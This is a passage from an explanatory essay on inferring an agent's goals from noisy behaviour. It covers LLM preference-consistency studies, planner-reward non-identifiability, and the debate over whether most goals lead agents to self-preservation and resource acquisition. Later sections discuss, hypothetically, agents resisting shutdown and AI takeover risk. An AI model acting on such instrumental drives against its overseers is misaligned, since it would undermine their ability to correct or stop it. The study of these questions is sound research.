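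A large number of rankings doesn't show that the choices are random, though. A voter who always picks the middle candidate on a left-right scale follows a rule that can be stated in one line. But with 10,000 candidates, explaining the voter's choices takes more than 9,400 rankings (counting only menus with an odd number of candidates). Explaining the choices of somebody who always picks the second-cheapest of $N$ wines takes only about $\log_2 N$ rankings, or five for a list of twenty. But those rankings have little to do with the natural explanation, which might be that she expects the cheapest wine to be bad.

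A small number of rankings can also be misleading. Two rankings explain the diner's orders neatly because it is easy to say when she uses each. If she switched between them arbitrarily from menu to menu, we would still count two rankings, but we would need up to one more bit per menu to record which one she used, and 20 dishes make over a million menus. Kalai and colleagues accept that their approach is crude in this respect and call for work on more structured explanations. They also agree that if we know the person's motives, we should include them in the description of the options before counting rankings.

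The left-or-right agent would need two rankings, one that prefers eating and one that prefers not eating. A random utility model adds a probability to each. But two rankings are enough to explain any run of two-way choices, so the small number doesn't show that the description fits this agent especially well. Reproducing the thousand steps still requires a list of the misses.

### Preferences and errors in language models

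Researchers have begun to apply similar tests to large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tests whether a model's stated preferences across many scenarios fit a consistent utility function, and reports that they fit better as models become more capable. A consistent ranking of only three outcomes is little evidence against random choice, because tossing a coin for each pair produces one three times out of four. With ten outcomes and 45 pairs, coin-tossing produces a consistent ranking about once in ten million tries, so it is a very unlikely explanation for one.

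Showing that a model's choices are more consistent than random ones doesn't show that preferences caused them. Critics object that a model's answers can change with the wording of a question or the order of the options. Suppose a model always picks the option it reads first, and the experimenter always lists the outcomes in alphabetical order. The answers then form a perfectly consistent ranking from A to Z, but every answer changes if the experimenter reverses the order. Such a study therefore has to ask each question in both orders and count a preference only if the model picks the same outcome both times.

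*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides errors into squared bias (a steady tendency towards a particular wrong answer) and variance (inconsistency between attempts). It defines *error-incoherence* as variance's share of the total error, and reports that in a synthetic environment variance comes to dominate as models grow. This needn't contradict the finding about preferences, since the total error may shrink at the same time. If we score the left-or-right agent 1 for reaching the food and 0 for missing it, its average squared error is 0.1, of which 0.01 is squared bias and 0.09 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 90%. An agent that tosses a coin has an average squared error of 0.5, half of it variance, so its error-incoherence is only 50%. When an agent's misses are random, its error-incoherence rises as it misses less often, so we need to know the total error as well as variance's share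 of it.

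## What a good fit does and does not tell you

A good fit does not by itself show what an agent's goal is or how it will behave in other situations. Suppose the description "it wants food, but tosses a coin on 20% of steps" has passed every test so far for the left-or-right agent. It is short, does better than rival descriptions and predicts much better than chance. Even so, bringing the food closer helps the agent only if food really is its goal, and not just one of several goals that fit its behaviour equally well. Nor is the fit enough to tell us whether the agent will resist being switched off.

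### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who already knows a person's environment and complete policy, so watching for longer would add nothing. The observer wants to find the person's reward function $R$, which gives each action in each state a number from −1 to 1. Because people aren't perfectly rational, the observer also needs a *planner* $p$, the procedure, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. The pair $(p, R)$ fits the person's policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

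Without any limits on the planner, every reward function fits every policy $\pi$, because the planner can ignore the reward and always output $\pi$. So behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function.

This matters to anyone who acts on the agent's behalf. Suppose a meal is worth 1 to the agent and a missed meal −1, or the other way round, and we don't know which. If we always take it to the food and it turns out to hate eating, it loses 2 per step compared with the best policy. Tossing a coin limits the average loss to 1 per step in either case. According to a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which Armstrong and Mindermann apply here, we can't do better in general, because every policy loses at least half the maximum possible loss under some reward function.

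Results like this often disappear once one prefers simple hypotheses to complicated ones. A planner that ignores the reward seems contrived, and one might hope that it takes more bits to describe than a sensible planner. To see why it doesn't, take an agent with three states. When the food is on the left it goes left, and when the food is on the right it goes right, but if there is a loud noise while the food is on the right, it goes left. Most people would think that it wants food and that the noise makes it panic. Three other pairs fit as well:

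| State | What it does | Rewards for left and right: indifferent planner | Greedy planner | Anti-greedy planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food on the left | left | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Food on the right | right | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, −1 |
| Food on the right, loud noise | left | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | −1, 0 |

The indifferent planner ignores the rewards and always outputs "left, right, left". The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and its rewards are the indicator function. The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest reward, and its rewards are the negative of the indicator function.

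None of these *degenerate* pairs involves hunger or panic, and they have very different implications for the agent's welfare. Under the indifferent planner, nothing matters to the agent. Under the greedy planner, it gets exactly what it wants at every step, even while running away from the food. Under the anti-greedy planner, it always picks the worst option.

### Why the degenerate pairs are short

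Anyone who has a pair that fits can run its planner on its reward function and get the policy. So the policy can't be much more complex than the pair. In the other direction, anyone who has the policy can build each degenerate pair by adding a few lines of code. Suppose the shortest program for a policy takes 1,000 bits and each of these conversions adds at most 50. Then every pair that fits takes at least 950 bits, and each degenerate pair takes at most 1,050. (The lower bound works like the earlier proof that a utility function is at least as complex as the actions it explains.)

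Bit counts depend on the language, so Armstrong and Mindermann restrict the result to languages in which the conversions are short. They think any reasonable language meets this condition.

Changing the measure of complexity doesn't help much. A penalty on long running times would count against the greedy planner, which has to run the whole policy once for every action it compares. But the indifferent planner runs the policy only once, and a greedy planner that can read the code of its reward function can extract the policy and run it directly. Penalising only the reward function favours the indifferent planner, whose reward is zero everywhere, while penalising only the planner favours the greedy one. Some people have suggested requiring the two to be about equally complex, but one can meet that requirement by using the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy planner in the rest.

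A reward function and its negation also take about the same number of bits. For any planner $p$, define the planner $-p$ by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$-p(-R) = p(R),$$

so if one pair fits, the pair with both signs reversed fits too, and it needs only two more minus signs. For the left-or-right agent, the reversed pair describes an agent that wants to avoid food and fails nine times out of ten. As the thousand-step run showed, listing the exceptions takes 474 bits either way.

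Ngo's amended description avoids this problem without mentioning it. An agent that takes the best action except when it tosses a fair coin fails to take the best action on at most half of its steps on average, however often it tosses, so an agent that misses the food 10% of the time can't be trying to avoid it. But this conclusion follows from the form of the noise model, not from the data.

These results are for deterministic policies, but a footnote extends them to policies that depend on the whole history or use pseudo-random numbers. They therefore cover the left-or-right agent if its tosses come from a pseudo-random generator. With real coin tosses, the indifferent planner still works if planners may output probabilities, because it can output "90% towards the food" as easily as a fixed move. Reversing both signs also still works. The greedy planner fails because it never mixes two actions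 with different rewards.

### What the proof leaves open

The results so far show that several silly pairs are close to the shortest, but not that the sensible pair is longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for that second claim separately and call it a conjecture.

One of their reasons is that a sensible account of a human being has to describe biases in great detail. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. The planner must specify how strong this bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, not just that it exists. They also point out that people disagree about what is irrational. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about the right answer to Allais's choices, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument. A sensible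 pair would therefore contain information about whoever judged what was irrational, as well as the information in the policy. Finally, people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years and haven't found one.

A critic on LessWrong thought that these reasons prove too much, because they would also make a preference for simplicity useless in physics, a conclusion most people don't draw. We explain events by laws and initial conditions, but one could also suppose that the universe began as an empty void, with a "law" that lists everything that happens afterwards. This "law" is only slightly longer than the shortest description of events, while the real laws are complicated and took centuries to find. Still, the real laws may be the shortest way to generate the events, and a person's real planner and reward may likewise be the shortest way to generate the policy.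 The planner and reward contain information beyond the policy, but this doesn't make them longer, since the laws of physics also contain information about things that never happened.

I think the critic is right that the conjecture needs a better argument. "Close to the shortest" is also weaker than it sounds, because if each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, a pair of 950 bits is $2^{100}$ times as likely as one of 1,050. The conjecture is probably false for the left-or-right agent, because "it wants food and misses 10% of the time" is about as short as a description of its policy can be.

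Reversing the signs is harder to dismiss. Armstrong raised it in reply, and the critic wondered whether it would also count against simplicity in every other field. But reversing two signs that cancel out in a physical theory changes nothing we might do with the theory, whereas reversing the signs of the planner and the reward changes whether we should bring the agent food or take it away. One version may be simpler by a few bits, but more observations can't help us choose between them, because both predict the same actions.

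Armstrong also said that the split into planner and reward is a stance we take towards an agent, rather than a natural fact about the world. He takes this stance to find out what the agent would like and provide it.

### Assumptions that pick out a goal

Armstrong and Mindermann's proposed remedy is to add *normative assumptions*. These are assumptions we can't get from observation alone, about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. People evidently share many of them, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being foolish.

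Their example is a game of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. Calling is rational under both reward functions, even though they are exact opposites in this situation.

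Looking inside Alice might help. If her decision procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above 50%, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below 50%, she wants Bob. But this works only if we know which part of her brain represents her chance of winning, and nothing labels that part for us. We could also show her Bob's cards and see whether she still calls, but inferring what she wants from that assumes that she doesn't act against her own interests.

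If we assume that the left-or-right agent does better than chance at getting what it wants, we can exclude the food-hater. The assumption is mild, but it can be false. A gambler who keeps betting on a losing system may do worse than chance, and we would then wrongly conclude that he wants to lose.

### What random choices reveal about the strength of a preference

Once an observer has accepted a noise model, an agent's errors can reveal more about its goal than perfect choices would. Suppose an agent chooses between berries and nuts. If it always takes berries, we learn that it prefers berries, but not by how much. If it takes them 80% of the time and errs according to Boltzmann choice, the odds are 4 to 1, so the utility gap is

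$$U(\text{berries}) - U(\text{nuts}) = \frac{\ln 4}{\beta} \approx \frac{1.39}{\beta}.$$

Suppose it also takes nuts over seeds 60% of the time, a gap of about $0.41/\beta$. Adding the gaps gives odds of 6 to 1, or 86%, for berries over seeds. We can also predict its choice between nuts for certain and an even chance of berries or seeds. The gamble is worth slightly more on average, so it should take the nuts only 38% of the time. We would learn only the order of preference from a perfect maximiser's choices among the three foods, and that order is compatible with taking either the nuts or the gamble. To learn more, we would have to offer it gambles.

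The estimate is fairly rough. After 100 choices, an observed share of 80% is compatible with true probabilities from about 72% to 88%, so the gap could be anywhere from about $0.9/\beta$ to $2.0/\beta$. The method works worst for very reliable agents. If the agent takes berries a thousand times out of a thousand, the gap must be large, but we can't tell how large.

All of this depends on the noise model. An epsilon-greedy agent that chooses by coin toss 40% of the time also takes berries over nuts 80% of the time, but it would do so whether the gap was tiny or huge, and it would take nuts over seeds just as often. An observer who assumed Boltzmann choice would then predict berries over seeds 94% of the time, and would notice the error when the agent chose berries only 80% of the time. With only two foods, the observer could not detect the error this way. Armstrong and Mindermann note that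 systematic mistakes cause similar trouble. If somebody who wants to stop smoking lights a cigarette every evening, an observer who assumes random errors will become more confident each time that they want to smoke. Later work, such as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), studies wrong assumptions of this kind in more detail.

The calculation also gives an answer when there is no goal. It assigns a bent coin that lands heads 80% of the time a utility gap of $1.39/\beta$ between heads and tails. So one can measure the strength of a preference this way only after establishing by other means that the preference exists.

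Even with the right noise model and unlimited data, some reward functions cannot be told apart. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, group together reward functions that would produce exactly the same data. For example, doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, so the data cannot fix the units of reward.

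A less obvious case is *potential shaping*, which adds bonuses and penalties that cancel out. Suppose an agent likes to eat in the kitchen, and each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the step before. Now add a bonus of 9 when the agent enters the kitchen, a penalty of 1 for each step it stays there and a penalty of 10 when it leaves. If the agent starts outside the kitchen, these additions sum to zero after discounting, whatever it does. If it enters and stays for good, the discounted penalties for staying add up to 9, which cancels the bonus. So we can't tell from the agent's behaviour, random or not, whether it enjoys arriving in the kitchen or only cares about the meal.

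Skalse and colleagues point out that this ambiguity needn't matter. If a group of reward functions all have the same optimal policy, an observer who only wants a good policy can pick any of them. Potential shaping is harmless in this sense in every environment, but other ambiguities are harmless only while the environment stays the same. Suppose a door leads to berries or nuts with equal chance. An agent that values berries at 10 and nuts at 0 behaves like one that values both at 5. If the door is later changed so that it always leads to nuts, only the second agent will still want to go through it.

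### Whether most goals lead to the same means

Ngo was originally arguing against the claim that most utility functions lead agents to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Alex Turner, who had proved theorems about this, replied that he made the claim only for reward functions. He shared Ngo's intuition that it might fail for utility functions drawn uniformly over whole histories.

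Turner thought that reward functions have a structure that utility functions over histories lack. Rewards usually add up over time, so an agent that finds a way to earn reward can keep using it. They also depend on what the agent observes rather than on every detail of the universe's history, so a way of earning reward tends to work in many situations. An agent that has found one therefore gains by staying around to use it.

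How often an action is optimal can depend on whether random utilities are assigned to outcomes or to sequences of actions. For example, a robot presses one button to keep its arm or another to drop it for good, then presses one of three further buttons. If it still has its arm, these move a block to place 1, 2 or 3; otherwise the block stays at place 4. If each place gets a random reward from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so keeping the arm is optimal for three-quarters of the reward functions. But if every sequence of button presses gets its own random utility, keeping the arm is optimal only half the time, because three of the six sequences keep it.

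When the rewards depend on the block's final place, a robot that presses a random button 10% of the time, and otherwise plans as if it never will, keeps its arm in 72.5% of cases instead of 75%. If it presses every button at random, it keeps its arm half the time, whatever the rewards are. A moderate amount of randomness therefore hardly weakens Turner's claim. But Ngo's example counts against the broader claim about all utility functions, because the complicated functions that fit every random press belong to the class in which keeping the arm has no advantage.

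Whether a slightly random agent survives depends on its kind of randomness. Suppose that at every step it can take a sensible action or walk off a cliff. If 10% of its actions are coin tosses, it walks off the cliff with a probability of 5% per step and survives a hundred steps about 0.6% of the time, regardless of how strongly it prefers to survive. A Boltzmann agent that makes 5% errors when an error loses it 1 point would fall less than once in a trillion steps if falling lost it 10 points. Knowing that an agent pursues its goal 90% of the time is therefore a poor basis for predicting self-preservation unless one also knows how its errors depend on the stakes.

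Ngo also objected that Turner's theorems concerned optimal policies, which he thought were different from skill and more like a cheat sheet that lists the right answer to everything. The optimal policy in anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, so he didn't expect it to help predict what real agents do. He thought that how an agent gets its goals matters too. A randomly initialised neural network trained on a random reward function will probably get stuck doing something mediocre and never develop anything like a goal.

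Turner replied at the time that simplified models are a sensible place to start. He later added a note that Ngo had been right about optimal policies, and that not listening had been a serious error which made his work much less useful. He still thought the theorems were interesting, but as results about the utility functions an agent might use internally when it plans, not about optimal policies for a reward function.

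### Being able to model something as a maximiser

Another reader of Ngo's post tried to explain the disagreement by the difference between maximising a simple utility function and merely having some utility function that fits. Few agents, and perhaps no physical ones, maximise a simple utility function. Every agent has some utility function that fits, including imitators, whose complicated utility functions somebody has selected to match some other behaviour.

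The reader took Ngo to mean that agents further from the narrow class are less likely to pursue the usual instrumental goals. This seemed true to the reader but not very troubling, since people are trying to build smart robots, not random ones. Because some utility function fits even the random robot, Ngo preferred not to reason through utility functions and talked instead about goal-directed agents, meaning ones that choose actions because of their expected consequences. A robot that is random 10% of the time could be goal-directed and a wholly random one isn't, though both belong to the universal class.

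Shah similarly concluded that we cannot tell whether a very capable machine has goals from the fact that it must look like an expected-utility maximiser. He imagined a universe without chance, in which the machine can predict everything perfectly. There the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem establishes little more than that the machine's preferences are transitive, which is not enough to infer that it will take over the world. Intelligence is not enough either, because a machine could in principle predict the future very well and never use its predictions when it acts.

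Shah still thought that people would quite likely build capable systems that pursue goals, but for reasons that don't come from the theorem.

Ronny Fernandez accepted Shah's argument but objected that, while one can trivially model a system as a maximiser, it is not trivial that this is the *best* way to predict it. If it is, he argued, the system will seem goal-directed. "Best" can mean that the model saves effort. It is usually easier to predict a chess program by considering what one would play to win than by working through its code by hand. "Best" can also mean that the model gives a shorter program. For a robot that only twitches, a program that prints "twitch" over and over is shorter than one that models the universe and calculates which twitch maximises some strange utility function.

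Fernandez expected most systems that pass this test to pursue the usual instrumental goals. If the best way to predict a system is to ask what we would do if we had its goal, the answer will often include staying in operation and gathering resources.

An agent with 10% random actions can pass the test in the second sense. In the left-or-right world, it takes the wrong action on 5% of its steps, and including a 50-bit goal makes the description shorter after about 80 steps. A wholly random agent fails because "it tosses a coin" is shorter than any description that adds a goal. So far, Fernandez's criterion separates the two agents correctly.

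However, passing the test in the left-or-right world is weak evidence of instrumental goals, because the reactive rule "move to the side where the food is" fits the agent's behaviour there about as well as the goal of eating does. Putting a fence in front of the food would help distinguish the two. An agent that wants to eat should walk round the fence, apart from the odd random step, while an agent that follows the rule will keep walking into it. Without a test like this, a good fit gives little reason to expect the agent to protect itself or gather resources.

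Shah objected that the criterion depends on how much the observer knows. Many people's best model of their laptop is that it wants things, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world. One reply in the discussion was that the criterion isn't meant to identify dangerous systems, since a mouse has goals and isn't dangerous. The danger grows with how powerful an optimiser one has to assume to predict the system well. This seems right to me, and the version of the criterion based on program length is less exposed to Shah's objection, because a person's ignorance doesn't make a program shorter.

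### Pressure towards coherence

In 2021 Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued that Shah's conclusion was too strong. Although any behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility, an agent under pressure to be coherent may still be more likely to behave in some ways than in others. She also thought that an agent's coherence depends on its actual preferences and beliefs, not only on whether somebody can find a utility function that fits its actions.

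In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for \$5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for \$7, and then accepts a \$1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays \$6 for a membership that is no better than the one for \$5. Some utility function fits these purchases, such as one that assigns value to agreeing to offers. But if the program's actual goals are for the user to have a good membership and keep their money, it is wasting a dollar a week by its own standards and has a reason to change.

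Grace thought that such changes usually leave an agent close to where it started but less conflicted. If it sometimes trades a red ball for ten blue ones and sometimes for fifteen, it will more likely settle on about twelve than come to care strongly about a particular sequence of trades. Because it stops working against itself, it will pursue its goals better on average. The pressure to change could come from the agent itself, from whoever designs or selects it, or from competition with more coherent agents.

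She didn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. People still give inconsistent answers to Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. She also allowed that the argument may not apply to a creature with nothing like preferences. In the discussion that followed, she and Shah found they mostly agreed. Her argument was about the step from having weak goals to pursuing them consistently, while he doubted the earlier step, from being intelligent to having any goals.

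More recently, a critic of Shah's post argued that training already discourages preferences over whole histories. If training scores a system by its later results, a system that goes round in circles gets worse scores, even if it likes doing that best. Another commenter replied that this is a good reason to expect a system to care about outcomes, but that it is an additional premise of the kind Shah had asked for.

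For an agent with 10% random actions, the effect of such pressure depends on why it acts at random. If the random actions are a defect, they make it miss 5 meals in every 100 steps, and it would gain by removing them. We should then expect the noise to shrink and the goal to stay the same, so a noise model that fits today's behaviour may stop fitting while the inferred goal remains correct. If the agent randomises because reliable choices would take more information than they are worth, there is no waste to remove. If it randomises to keep an opponent guessing, removing the random actions would make it worse at getting what it wants.

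A random number generator wired to a motor has no conflicting urges to resolve, so it should keep moving at random until it breaks. But an agent that does have conflicting urges can behave just as randomly. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are standing still, but the second will probably drive off once its passengers agree. Similarly, an agent with equally strong urges to approach food and to avoid it might go each way half the time. Any measure based on its past moves would detect no goal, but the agent could start seeking food reliably as soon as the urge to approach became stronger.
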